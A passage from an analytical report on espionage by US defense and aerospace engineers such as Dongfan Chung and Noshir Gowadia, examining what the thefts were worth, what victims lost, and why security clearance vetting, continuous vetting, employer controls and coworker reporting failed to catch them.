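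A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit. The median informant supplied four items, while one who worked at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. Espionage helped most in East German industries that were already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers could understand and use what they received. But East Germany also tended to do less research of its own where it stole more.

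These results can't be used to estimate the value of what Chung or Gowadia knew, because the 16 industries were civilian and the economists left out keywords that referred to the military or the aerospace industry. East Germany also faced a trade embargo, so it had fewer legal ways of getting foreign technology than China has had. But the finding about quality applies to aerospace too, and one good answer about a nozzle could be worth more than 300,000 pages.

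### Copying a weapon

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that aerospace may be an especially hard field in which to profit from stolen documents. They hold that copying a rival's weapon saves time and money only if the imitator can acquire the necessary industrial base fairly easily and the innovator's know-how spreads fairly easily. Both conditions held around 1900. Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

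Since then weapons have become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Every added component can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. In a jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimeter in the clearance around a rotating part can matter.

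Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such faults is tacit, learned through practice and not written down, and it is spread among thousands of specialists. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli said that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to make certain materials. Andrea Gilli added that a country can no longer reproduce a foreign weapon by kidnapping "one key engineer". In their article, the two compared Imperial Germany, which soon matched Britain's battleships, with China, which was struggling to imitate the American F-22 stealth fighter. Mauro Gilli said in the interview that China had been working on aircraft engines since the 1980s and had invested more than $20 billion in them in the previous decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

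Some of the requests to American engineers fit this argument well. Chung's hosts in Nanchang asked how to calculate fatigue life, and the list of requests in Chi Mak's house included manufacturing standards. The shuttle database contained specifications for work processes. The people making these requests seem to have known that drawings were not enough and wanted the methods behind them. Written procedures can supply part of what a drawing lacks, although a technician may still need years of practice to follow them well.

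Gilli and Gilli asked whether a country can copy an entire advanced weapon, which is harder than what most spies need to achieve. China already had a cruise missile program when it hired Gowadia, and it wanted one component for it. A recipient may also want to defeat a weapon rather than build it. The B-2's lock-on range, for example, would be useful even to an air force whose country could not manufacture any part of the aircraft. Mauro Gilli accepted that systems for countering a weapon are often much cheaper than the weapon.

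Other scholars are less confident that complexity protects the leader. Michael Horowitz had warned that military technology could become more "lootable" as it draws more on commercial technology. Gilli and Gilli's evidence on Chinese engines is also several years old, and they argued that imitation takes long experience, not that it is impossible. If they are right, stolen documents help a country most when it has been building similar machines for decades, as China now has.

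### What the victims lost

A company can lose a great deal even if the thief gains little. Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage against American companies, 79 percent of them attributed to China. The information reached its intended recipient in 126 cases, and the other 38 attempts failed. The economists compared the targeted companies' revenue and research spending before and after the spying began with those of other companies in the same industry.

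Where the theft succeeded, revenue and research spending were about 40 percent lower within five years than the comparison implied. Where it failed, there was no such decline. American exports in the industries China targeted fell 60 percent over ten years, while Chinese exports showed no net gain.

Effects this large call for caution. A big company sells many products, and it is hard to see how one theft could usually cost it two fifths of its revenue. It is also unclear who took the lost business if Chinese exporters did not. The comparison with failed attempts is the strongest part of the design, but it includes only 38 failures, and for research spending the economists could not statistically distinguish successful thefts from failed ones. Chinese exports rose even in industries where an attempt had failed, which makes the estimate for China especially doubtful. Kao and Tadepalli also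 note that they could study only cases that somebody detected and reported.

Their results may not carry over to defense contractors. A paint maker can lose customers to a cheaper copy, but the Pentagon will not start buying missile sensors from a Chinese company that has learned to make them. The main harm from the theft of a military design is that the weapon may work less well against an enemy who understands it. The armed forces bear that harm, and it does not appear in the contractor's accounts.

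Officials have nevertheless attached dollar figures to several aerospace and defense cases, and the figures measure different things:

- In Chung's case, a prosecutor told the court that Boeing had spent $50 million developing the Delta IV fueling technology. This is what the technology cost to create. Boeing still had it after the theft, and no evidence showed that a competitor had received it.
- In Gong's case, the Department of Justice said the stolen information was among secrets worth "hundreds of millions of dollars", without publishing a calculation. The judge ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution. The two figures do not contradict each other, because restitution covers a victim's losses and not the full value of a secret the victim still owns.
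- In Williams's case, the loss of $35 million has somewhat better support, because he admitted it in his plea agreement. A higher loss can lengthen a sentence, so he had a reason to dispute an inflated number, although defendants also accept figures as part of a bargain. The Department of Justice did not publish a breakdown.

Companies' own estimates are somewhat informative. Kao and Tadepalli found that the drop in revenue was concentrated in cases where the victim had claimed above-median damages, so larger claims seem to indicate more serious thefts. But the companies assess the value themselves, and individual dollar figures can be inaccurate even if their ranking is roughly right.

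Prices are often better documented than damage. Williams had to forfeit $1.3 million, and China paid Gowadia at least $110,000. Buyers presumably expect a secret to be worth at least what they pay for it, so these sums are a rough minimum for the value they expected. The sums are a poor measure of the harm to the victim, which in Williams's case was about 27 times the forfeited amount if the admitted loss is correct.

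The most serious official claims are of military harm, and there is even less public evidence for them. US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said Williams's tools "would have allowed Russia to access millions of digital devices", but the government did not identify any device broken into with them. Williams did acknowledge harming the American and Australian intelligence communities. The judge in Gowadia's case had no evidence of actual harm. The government may know more than it has published, since explaining how a leak weakened a weapon could reveal the weakness.

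## Why government vetting missed them

Dongfan Chung held a Secret clearance for 29 years, and Noshir Gowadia worked on closely guarded stealth technology before his clearance ended in 1997. The officials who vetted such engineers tried to judge whether they were honest, solvent and free of foreign pressure. The officials did not check what the engineers did with documents, and they relied heavily on what the engineers told them.

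### The form and the investigation

Vetting starts with the applicant's questionnaire. The government used the same three forms for more than 30 years and has only recently begun to replace them, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

Investigators then check the answers against police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant. For a Secret clearance like Chung's, they have traditionally relied mainly on records.

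Investigators can find a bankruptcy or an arrest in the United States from records much more easily than they can find a friendship. An engineer's dinner with a Chinese consul does not appear in his credit file. A colleague might mention that the engineer had been to China, but would probably not know what he had discussed there.

Between investigations, clearance holders had to report changes in their lives themselves. Self-reporting works best with honest people, who are the least likely to be spying. An official quoted in Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting* said people "forgot to report" foreign travel, arrests, lawsuits and changes in marital status, but some of these omissions were probably deliberate. Benjamin Bishop, the contractor who gave secrets to his Chinese girlfriend, reported her under a man's name.

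### The decision

An adjudicator weighs the investigators' findings under 13 written guidelines, which cover subjects such as allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct. One guideline concerns the handling of protected information, but an adjudicator can apply it only to violations that someone has noticed and recorded.

*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) counted how many of 173 known spies had the kinds of problems adjudicators look for. Of those who began spying in the 1980s, 41 percent had misused drugs and 24 percent had abused alcohol. Of the 37 who began between 1990 and 2007, only one was known to have used illegal drugs, and 8 percent had abused alcohol. The later spies were also older, with 46 percent over 40. Debt remained about as common.

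The drug and alcohol checks were therefore better suited to the young servicemen who tried to sell secrets in the 1980s than to middle-aged professionals. The figures come from public sources with many gaps, so they probably understate how many spies had each problem. They also cannot show how well the checks worked overall, because nobody knows how many of the people denied clearances would have become spies if they had been given access to secrets.

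Chung would have looked like a low security risk. He had a wife, a son and steady work in the industry, and Carney, the trial judge, mentions no debts, arrests or drinking problem. The only obvious warning sign was that he was born in China, as were many loyal engineers.

Foreign ties have become more common among known spies. According to Herbig, 58 percent of those who began spying after 1990 had relatives or close friends abroad. But an adjudicator cannot judge from that percentage how likely an applicant with relatives abroad is to spy, because it does not count the people with such ties who never spied.

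### Five or ten years until the next check

The government reinvestigated clearance holders at fixed intervals, a process called periodic reinvestigation. ClearanceJobs describes the old system as a check "every five or ten years". By the 2000s the standard interval was five years for Top Secret and ten for Secret. Practice in the 1970s and 1980s was less uniform, and it is unclear how regularly the government reinvestigated people with only a Secret clearance.

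Many spies could start and finish between two background checks. Of the people in Herbig's 2008 study who began spying after 1990, 40 percent were caught within a year, 41 percent spied for between one and five years, and 19 percent lasted longer. If someone with a Secret clearance spied for two years, starting at a random point in a ten-year reinvestigation cycle, the chance of a reinvestigation during that time was one in five. With a five-year cycle, it was two in five.

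Backlogs made the actual intervals between reinvestigations longer. Around 2000, the Defense Department estimated that roughly half a million reinvestigations were overdue. New applicants waited too. At a 2024 Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, a speaker recalled a time when a Top Secret clearance took about two years on average, and said the backlog had since fallen to a steady level of about 200,000 cases.

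Slow investigations matter more for spies who stay only briefly than for those like Chung, who was in place for decades. Chenguang Gong, for example, left his company after less than four months. In early 2025, agencies took an average of 206 days to process the fastest 90 percent of new Top Secret clearances, according to *Personnel Vetting*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Czyz, 2026). If Gong's job had required a new clearance at that level, he could have left before the government decided whether to grant it.

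### What Chung's reinvestigations might have found

If the ten-year interval had applied to Chung throughout, investigators would have checked him again around 1983 and 1993. There was little to find in 1983, because the first documented request for information came in 1985. By 2003, when the next check would have been due, his clearance had ended, so 1993 was probably the best opportunity to catch him.

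By then Chung had visited Chinese aviation officials and repeatedly hosted Gu Weihao. His journals also record dinners in 1991 with a department director from China's aviation ministry and with two Chinese consuls. Carney notes that Chung's clearance required him to disclose foreign travel and contacts with foreign officials, but does not say whether he did. Neither court discusses any reinvestigation. The public evidence does not show when investigators reviewed him, what he told them or whether anyone asked about China.

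Prosecutors did not charge Chung with lying on a clearance form, but this is weak evidence that he told the truth, because the five-year statute of limitations would have barred a charge over a form from 1993.

Investigators had few independent ways to discover Chung's contacts if he concealed them, and an adjudicator may have accepted an innocent explanation if he disclosed them. Carney mentions that a Chinese delegation visited Rockwell in 1990 and that Chung had a presentation written for it, which left out the sensitive details in his other briefings. Knowing Chinese aviation engineers could have seemed a normal part of his job. Gu had also suggested cover stories, such as visiting relatives, that an investigator would hear from many honest travelers.

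The two possibilities require different remedies. Better travel records could have exposed a trip that Chung hid, but they would have added little if he had reported it and officials had approved it.

### After a clearance ends

Vetting is tied to a person's need for access, so it largely stops when that need ends. Former clearance holders still have a legal duty to protect what they learned, and most sign a nondisclosure agreement, but they no longer have to explain their travel or finances to a security office.

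All the sales that prosecutors proved against Gowadia fell into this gap, as did John Charlton's attempts to sell Navy documents he had kept when he retired from Lockheed.

Herbig reports that the share of spies without a clearance rose from 20 percent of those who began before 1980 to 28 percent in the 1980s and 37 percent after 1990. These figures overstate the problem of spying by former clearance holders because they also count people who never had a clearance, such as a truck driver and several housewives. Some of them stole documents, while others relied on someone with access or passed on sensitive but unclassified material.

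Officials could keep monitoring former clearance holders, but they would have to collect financial and travel records on a great many people who no longer work for the government or its contractors. Most of what those people know also loses value over time, though a basic fact about an aircraft still in service may stay valuable for decades.

Some people remain in the government's database for a time after they leave their jobs because they are still eligible for access, but it is unclear how closely officials follow up on alerts about them.

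### Controlled data outside the clearance system

When Chung made his last downloads, in 2003, his clearance had apparently ended. But the shuttle database was unclassified, so no government official had to assess him before Boeing let him use it again.

Even while he held a clearance, the government was vetting him for access to information other than what he took. The same was true of Wei Sun, the Raytheon engineer. Because both men had passed a government check, their employers may have trusted them more with company files the check didn't cover, though neither case shows that this happened.

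According to Carney, Chung printed his large batch of shuttle specifications in 2002, after learning that he would be laid off. This was the most suspicious activity of his last year as an employee, and only Boeing could see it. A government investigator checking his credit and criminal record that summer would not have found it.

### How continuous vetting works

According to GAO, continuous vetting combines automated searches with some investigations triggered by a date or an event. The searches cover public and government data and agencies' own information. The main sources are criminal, terrorism and financial databases, foreign travel data and public records.

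When a match produces an alert, staff check whether it concerns the right person, whether anyone has already reported the matter, and how serious it is. They may close the alert, ask the person to explain, or investigate further. An adjudicator can then decide whether the person should keep the clearance.

The government still depends partly on self-reporting, and people can leave things out. Since May 2026, DCSA has required contractor staff at every clearance level to submit an updated questionnaire every five years. People with Secret clearances were previously on a ten-year cycle.

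The automatic checks are a clear improvement for anything that appears in a database. Under the old system, an arrest a month after an investigation could go unnoticed for years if the employee did not report it. Doubleday's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far* reports on a GAO survey in which most agencies said continuous vetting had helped them reduce risk, save money or work more efficiently. Contractors were less impressed with the wider reform. Forty-five percent saw no change in their ability to manage risk when bringing in new staff, and 24 percent said they could not judge.

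These are opinions, not measurements of how many harmful insiders the government stopped. The published results mostly count alerts, including how many gave officials new information. The counts are useful evidence that people fail to report things such as debts, but that is very different from committing espionage.

### Alerts, delays and audits in 2026

Continuous vetting now covers all the government's national security staff, GAO reported, citing the council in charge of the reform. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

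Czyz told Congress that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of 2025. Some alerts lead to a full investigation of the issue. The number of these cases waiting at DCSA tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

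According to Jamison's account of a September 2026 advisory committee meeting, the Department of Homeland Security reported handling more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter. This is several times the government-wide figure in the GAO testimony, so the two must count alerts differently. The department took an average of 13 days to review an alert and rated 92 percent low-risk, 6 percent medium-risk and 2 percent high-risk. That makes about 10,000 high-risk alerts in three months, most of which presumably have nothing to do with spying.

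Contractors complained at the same meeting that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor ManTech, asked DCSA to tell companies how long alerts should take to resolve and to involve their security officers in the process. DCSA said it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned and was collecting more information on how it handles alerts. In the earlier GAO survey, 35 percent of contractors had difficulty getting information about an alert on one of their own employees. This is a missed opportunity, because a company's security officer may know whether an employee with new debts has also been copying files.

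Much of the delay comes from an unfinished computer system, the National Background Investigation Services. The Defense Department began it in 2016, after hackers compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people, and expected to finish in 2019. It now aims to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027. The department spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones through fiscal year 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031.

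Czyz judged the program's new cost estimate reliable but not its schedule. The program had not identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, or measured its scheduling risks. Program officials replied that such methods did not suit the way they develop software. Given the history of missed dates, GAO has the stronger argument. A third of the agencies it surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting, which still runs on older systems.

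The Performance Accountability Council itself rated progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of its five grades, citing delays in improving continuous vetting. National security staff are due to move to the full version of continuous vetting in fiscal year 2028. The council had planned to finish enrolling people in other positions of public trust by September 2025, but enrollment had reached 54 percent by mid-2026. That second delay matters little for defense engineers with clearances, who are already enrolled.

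In July 2026, GAO was still urging the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to act on its recommendations for clearance oversight (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*).

### Which cases it might have flagged

The table applies today's checks to six earlier cases, assuming the government had enrolled everyone who held a clearance at the time. Nobody has tested the system on these cases, so the last column is a judgment.

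| Person | What the records might have shown | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| William Bell, Hughes | Bankruptcy and tax debts | Alert likely, around the time he began spying |
| Benjamin Bishop, contractor at Pacific Command | Little, since he disguised his girlfriend's identity on the forms | Alert unlikely |
| Shapour Moinian, cleared contractor | Travel to Hong Kong and through Shanghai | Travel alert possible, payments probably hidden |
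| Wei Sun, Raytheon | A personal trip to China | Travel alert possible, but no sign of the data on his laptop |
| Dongfan Chung, Rockwell and Boeing | Trips to China in 1985 and April 2001 | Travel alerts possible, but no sign of the papers at home |
| Noshir Gowadia, self-employed | Foreign wire transfers, cash and repeated trips | No alert, because his clearance had ended |

Bell is the clearest case for continuous vetting. The money trouble that made him useful to Polish intelligence would also have appeared in court and credit records. An alert from those records would not have revealed his friendship with Marian Zacharski or been enough to identify him as a likely spy, but it could have led to an interview, help with his debts or a limit on his access.

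The result of a travel alert for Chung, Sun or Moinian would have depended on how officials followed it up. An official who learned only that Chung had gone to China might have closed the case when Chung mentioned a lecture or a family visit. Comparing the trip with his reports of foreign contacts might have revealed contacts he had left out, if there were any. Knowing that officials make such comparisons could also persuade some people to report their travel honestly, or not to go.

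Travel records can fail to expose espionage even when officials examine them closely. Gowadia flew to Hong Kong and then entered mainland China without getting his passport stamped, so his airline bookings from the United States might not have shown that he went there. Recruiters who work online may not need their source to travel.

Gowadia had been outside the clearance system for about six years when he first traveled to China. If he had still been cleared, his pattern of foreign money and travel would have made him a good candidate for an alert, and a reviewer would have had good reason to investigate.

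## Why employers and colleagues missed them

Employers, not government investigators, were responsible for checking what engineers did with documents at work, and colleagues in the same office were best placed to notice a problem. Boeing had most of the usual security measures, and the courts found them reasonable. Even so, Dongfan Chung kept more than 300,000 pages at home, and there is no public sign that anyone at the company raised concerns before federal agents did.

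### What Boeing's controls could stop

Graber and the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California describe most of the measures in the table. The last comes from Devall's KPCC radio report, *Engineer convicted in economic espionage case*. The right-hand column is a judgment about why each measure did little to stop an engineer in Chung's position.

| Measure | Whom it mainly stops | Why it did not stop Chung |
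|---|---|---|
| Identity checks at the entrance | Outsiders | He worked there |
| Right to search bags and cars | Anyone leaving with papers, if guards search | A guard would have to know which papers could not leave |
| Training and confidentiality agreements | Careless or uninformed staff | He knew the rules |
| "Proprietary" markings | People unsure what is sensitive | Two of the four antenna papers had none |
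| Password and need-to-know for the shuttle database | Staff with no reason to use it | He had both |
| Order to store space program papers securely at the end of each workday | Visitors, cleaners and other staff | He could take papers before the end of the day |

The order to store papers securely is hard to reconcile with Graber's statement that none of the four antenna papers was under lock and key. Either the order did not cover those papers or engineers did not always follow it.

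Trade secret law requires owners to take only "reasonable measures" to keep their information secret. Courts apply this test after a theft to decide whether the owner took enough care to deserve legal protection. If the measures had to stop a dishonest employee, hardly any victim could win, because every theft would prove that the measures had been too weak.

To stop a spy who is allowed in the building, a company has to prevent the spy from taking documents out, or at least notice when it happens. Of the measures in the table, only a search at the exit could have done that. Graber writes that Boeing reserved the right to search, but does not say how often guards did so.

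Even rare searches can catch someone who carries papers out every day. If guards had searched one in a hundred departing employees at random, the chance of their searching Chung at least once in 240 working days would have been 91 percent. If he had made only five trips, each with a carload, the chance would have been about 5 percent.

A guard would also have had to recognize that the papers were sensitive. William Novak, Chung's supervisor, and Tony Chi, another Boeing engineer, later analyzed the content and sensitivity of the documents from Chung's home. Nobody at the gate could have made that assessment, especially of unmarked papers.

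### Papers on loan

Boeing did not let engineers take work documents home, but some took them anyway to finish an assignment. Novak testified that "guys would take some stuff home" and that they were supposed to bring it back "the next day or the next few days or whatever". Graber does not mention any record of the documents taken home or any check that they came back.

This informal exception gave a thief a ready explanation. A colleague who saw Chung leave with a binder could not tell by looking whether he was stealing it, and could assume he had work to finish. A sign-out sheet would have made an unsigned binder suspicious, although he could still have taken papers without signing.

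*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a similar exception at a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s. Staff leaving a vault of weapons-grade material had to pass through two radiation detectors. On Thursdays the institute switched off the more sensitive one, because a medical isotope plant next door kept setting it off. Everyone who worked there knew this, so any of them planning a theft would have chosen a Thursday. The institute and Boeing's engineers both had practical reasons for their exceptions, but the exceptions most helped the insiders the rules were meant to control.

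### Access without a limit on volume

Boeing checked whether an engineer could open the shuttle database, but apparently not how much he took from it. Chung downloaded more than 500 specifications shortly before his 2002 trip to China, and Graber does not mention anyone at Boeing asking him why. Boeing probably had the information it needed to ask, since the printouts showed the user's name and the time of the download.

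Paper document systems sometimes revealed by accident that someone was requesting an unusual number of documents. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, requested so many Top Secret documents that he became a burden on the clerk who had to log them. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003), a PERSEREC study, describes how his supervisor noticed this but at first considered him only a bad employee. An engineer downloading files does not burden a clerk, so a company has to deliberately look for unusual volume.

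The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* advises employers to log, monitor and audit what staff do online. A simple limit on downloads might have flagged Chung in 2002. But it would also have flagged engineers who had good reason to read hundreds of specifications, such as those investigating the *Columbia* accident, and someone would have had to sort out the false alarms.

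Boeing seems to have enforced need-to-know less strictly for papers than for the database. Chung had papers on the Delta IV rocket although, according to the indictment, he never worked on it. Agents also found in his house papers from defense contractors other than Boeing and Rockwell, according to the Department of Justice. A colleague may have lent him the Delta IV papers, or he may have taken them from a desk. Without knowing which, it is impossible to tell whether stricter rules on locking up papers or on lending them would have kept these from him.

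### The move, the layoff and the return

Agents found scores of binders in the crawl space under Chung's house, holding decades of shuttle stress reports, test results and design information. He may have acquired them in 1999, when his group moved to a smaller building and might have cleared out such a collection.

If engineers sorted their own papers to discard or store, Boeing could have discovered a missing box only if it had a list of what should arrive at the storage site. A list would not have helped with discarded papers, because nobody expected to see them again. That makes obsolete documents easy to steal, although a stress report can remain useful to another country's engineers long after the project ends.

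A departing engineer can keep classified papers despite the stricter rules for them, as Noshir Gowadia did when he left Northrop. The debriefing document he reportedly signed relied on him to keep his word.

Chung's layoff gave Boeing a specific reason to check his recent activity. The Software Engineering Institute recommends shutting off computer access when someone leaves, but that would not have stopped Chung, who had already made the downloads. To find them, Boeing would have had to review his activity in the weeks before he left.

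Boeing had a second chance to catch him when it brought him back in 2003. There is no public evidence that anyone looked at his earlier downloads before giving him access to the database again. He kept working there until the day agents searched his house in September 2006.

### Does long service lower suspicion?

Chung had spent about 29 years at Rockwell and Boeing when he was laid off. Prosecutor Greg Staples told the court that Chung had gained both companies' trust and used his job to steal from them, according to the Associated Press' *Engineer tried in spying case* (2009).

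Chung's long service could have helped him avoid suspicion. He had worked on many programs and still had papers from jobs he had left decades before, so he had in effect accumulated access. Colleagues who have known someone for years may also attribute odd behavior to personality. Chung's lawyer showed the judge photographs of papers and books stacked on the floor of his house and filling the bathtub. A coworker who knew he threw nothing away might have thought little of a full briefcase. Supervisors may be slow to question a friend, or someone whose knowledge the project depends on.

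All of this is plausible, but it is guesswork in Chung's case. Graber does not describe what Chung's colleagues thought of him, and there is no evidence that Novak was Chung's friend.

Bunn and Sagan warn managers about the "halo effect", the tendency to assume that employees they like are also trustworthy. Their examples include Leonid Smirnov, a trusted, long-time employee of a Russian nuclear plant who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992, and the guard who killed Ahmed Wali Karzai, an Afghan regional official, in 2011 after seven years with the family. But one of the two bodyguards who assassinated Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 was new to the job, so length of service cannot explain why she trusted him. She had refused to remove Sikh guards from her residence because she thought doing so would damage her reputation as a secular leader.

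The clearest case of an employer making exceptions for a valued employee comes from the Army. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) describes Clyde Conrad, a sergeant in Germany who sold NATO war plans to Hungary for more than $1 million. The Army normally moved soldiers in and out every three years, but Conrad spent more than 16 years overseas. His commanders considered him indispensable and let him stay. Army rules required a background check every five years, but nobody reinvestigated him between a check in 1978 and his retirement in 1985. His superiors' approval of the postings is evidence that his reputation contributed to the lax security.

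Camp wrote her nine case studies for a graduate course and published them through Sandia National Laboratories. None is about an engineer at a defense contractor, but one shows that a newcomer without a long record of loyal service can also escape suspicion. Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Turkey during the Second World War, located the ambassador's secret papers within days of starting work and photographed documents for Germany. The ambassador underestimated him because of his position and thought him too stupid to be a spy.

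These cases cannot show how much long service matters. Bunn and Sagan set out to collect failures, so they had little reason to include managers who caught a trusted employee early. Studying people who spied for decades is also somewhat circular, since they would not have lasted that long if their colleagues had been suspicious. Long acquaintance could even help an employer, because colleagues who know someone's habits are more likely to notice a change. A proper test would compare how often managers follow up the same warning sign in new and long-serving staff.

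A 2008 study by CERT, a program at the Software Engineering Institute, examined insiders who committed computer sabotage rather than espionage. According to the study, which Bunn and Sagan cite, 97 percent of the insiders had caused concern among supervisors or coworkers before they attacked. In 92 percent of the cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute.

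The 97 percent figure covers saboteurs and does not apply to spies. Saboteurs are often visibly angry, while spies have good reason to stay pleasant and productive. The figure also leaves out employees who worried their colleagues but never sabotaged anything.

### Colleagues who noticed and stayed silent

Some spies' colleagues saw what they were doing. Jerry Whitworth, a Navy member of John Walker's spy ring, copied a sensitive communications line without permission, kept classified papers in his personal locker and took others home. His coworkers knew about this but assumed he was trying to keep up with his work, and none of them reported him before his arrest. A Boeing engineer might have explained a colleague's habit of borrowing papers the same way.

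Conrad's colleagues had even more reason to suspect him. He showed off gold coins and asked at least four of them to join an illegal moneymaking scheme, but none of the four reported him. One later told investigators, "I just figured that Old Clyde had something going." Black-market trading was common in the Army at the time, so a colleague could suspect Conrad of a crime without suspecting espionage.

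After several spies were exposed in the mid-1980s, the government's Stilwell Commission reported in 1985 that in "virtually every recent espionage case" a supervisor or commander had known of conduct that might have affected the person's access to classified information if someone had recognized and reported it. The significance of such conduct is far easier to recognize once everyone knows the person was a spy.

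Wood and Marshall-Mies collected better evidence on how often people report. They describe a study of 4,721 reinvestigations at four agencies. When investigators interviewed supervisors, they learned something relevant to security in 2 to 5 percent of cases, depending on the agency. The figure was 1 to 3 percent for coworkers and 16 to 29 percent for former spouses.

Most people under reinvestigation had probably done nothing worth reporting, so the low figures do not prove that colleagues were hiding anything. The comparison with former spouses is also unfair, because investigators interviewed former spouses in only a few cases, and a divorce can itself come with money trouble or other problems.

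A second study avoids part of this difficulty because it covers 864 people whose clearances the Defense Department revoked in fiscal year 1998, so there was something to find in each case. For enlisted personnel, supervisors and the local security office each supplied 13 percent of the information about security problems. For contractor employees, supervisors supplied 5 percent and the security office 2 percent. Coworkers supplied no more than 1 percent in any group. Contractors therefore seem to have been a particularly poor source of information about their own staff, though few of these revocations can have involved spying.

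Wood and Marshall-Mies also interviewed 45 security officials and managers at 20 agencies and held discussions with supervisors and employees. People said they would report a clear threat, but they did not want to inform on a colleague for drinking, debt or a mental health problem. They feared damaging the person's career or suffering for it themselves. One supervisor said, "You don't want to play God." Many also did not know what they had to report.

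In a survey of the public, four-fifths said they would report a coworker who broke security rules, but what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do. Many also said they would first ask the person to stop. That is a decent way to treat a careless colleague, but it would alert a spy that someone was watching, and the spy could then hide the evidence.

Reporting a colleague can be risky even when the employer acts on the report. Krishnan Raghavan, a chief scientist at Boeing's satellite business, reported that a colleague who had come from Lockheed had nearly 9,000 pages of Lockheed documents. Boeing eventually fired the colleague, but it also laid off Raghavan about a year after his report, and he sued. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Finds Boeing Did Not Retaliate*, the company persuaded a jury that it had only been cutting costs. The jury may well have been right,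 but coworkers who knew only the order of events could still have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet.

Reporting does sometimes work. Pollard's supervisor wanted to get rid of him for other reasons but did not suspect a security problem until a coworker saw him carry a package of Top Secret material to a car late on a Friday afternoon. Investigators then confirmed that he was regularly taking secrets out of the building.

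Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, kept her job for five years after her colleague Reg Brown reported his suspicions about her in 1996. Brown had attended a briefing on what to look for. An investigator interviewed Montes but did not have enough evidence to open a formal case. He returned to the matter in 2000, when he learned that the FBI was looking for a Cuban spy. In the meantime, Montes had continued to do well, and her agency had chosen her for a competitive post at CIA headquarters. If colleagues report more suspicions, investigators also need a way to pursue those they cannot immediately prove.

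### Insider threat programs since 2016

Since 2016, federal rules have required every cleared contractor to run an insider threat program. The company must put a senior official with a clearance in charge. It must gather relevant information from across the business, including its security, personnel and computer departments, and tell the government about signs of a threat. It must monitor activity on classified computer systems and train cleared employees to recognize and report warning signs, before they get access to secrets and every year afterward. It must also review the program every year.

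According to DCSA's *Reporting the Threat*, contractors must promptly tell both the FBI and DCSA about actual, probable or possible espionage. This includes suspicious activity on unclassified systems if it is serious enough.

The requirement to monitor classified systems would not have covered Chung's downloads from the shuttle database, because the database was unclassified. Boeing would have had to report the downloads if they looked like possible espionage, but only after somebody noticed them.

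The strongest argument for these programs is that they can combine facts held by different departments. In September 2002, Boeing's managers knew they were laying Chung off, and its computer records could have shown that he was downloading hundreds of specifications. If he had reported his coming trip to China, the security office would have known about that too. Each fact had an innocent explanation, but together they would have justified talking to him. This reconstruction relies on hindsight, and the company would have had to run the same comparison on thousands of other employees.

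The government has also tried to make reporting less confusing. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a short list of serious behaviors that employees must report, leaving out most personal problems. *Personnel Security*, a resource page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, now offers such a list and describes its behaviors as requiring "little or no speculation". A shorter list should be easier to follow, but it would miss a spy whose visible behavior was ambiguous, as Whitworth's was to his coworkers.

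There is little public evidence that contractor programs catch spies. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an article drawing on PERSEREC's research, says that efforts to reduce some kinds of insider threat have improved but that significant gaps remain. This general assessment does not measure what contractors' programs have achieved. Peter Williams stole software from L3Harris Trenchant for about three years while the rules were in force. His case shows that a senior insider can still go undetected for that long, but not how many other thefts the programs prevented or cut short.

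A company's own review of its program is weak evidence, because the company has an interest in passing. Bunn and Sagan describe mock attacks on the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, which a contractor guarded. The contractor's managers told the guards beforehand which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers to expect. Some guards disabled the sensors that would have recorded them as shot. The force earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. An unannounced test by outsiders would be more informative. For example, they could have an engineer download several hundred files without warning the security office, and see whether anyone asked why.

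## How the engineers were caught and how long it took

Chenguang Gong's case is the clearest example of an employer catching its own engineer. Gong copied missile-sensor files from his work laptop in 2023. According to an affidavit published by the Department of Justice, company staff searched his office and found one of the three storage devices he had used. He gave evasive answers, then admitted the transfers, and the company fired him less than four weeks after he began copying. The FBI searched his home on May 8 and arrested him the following February.

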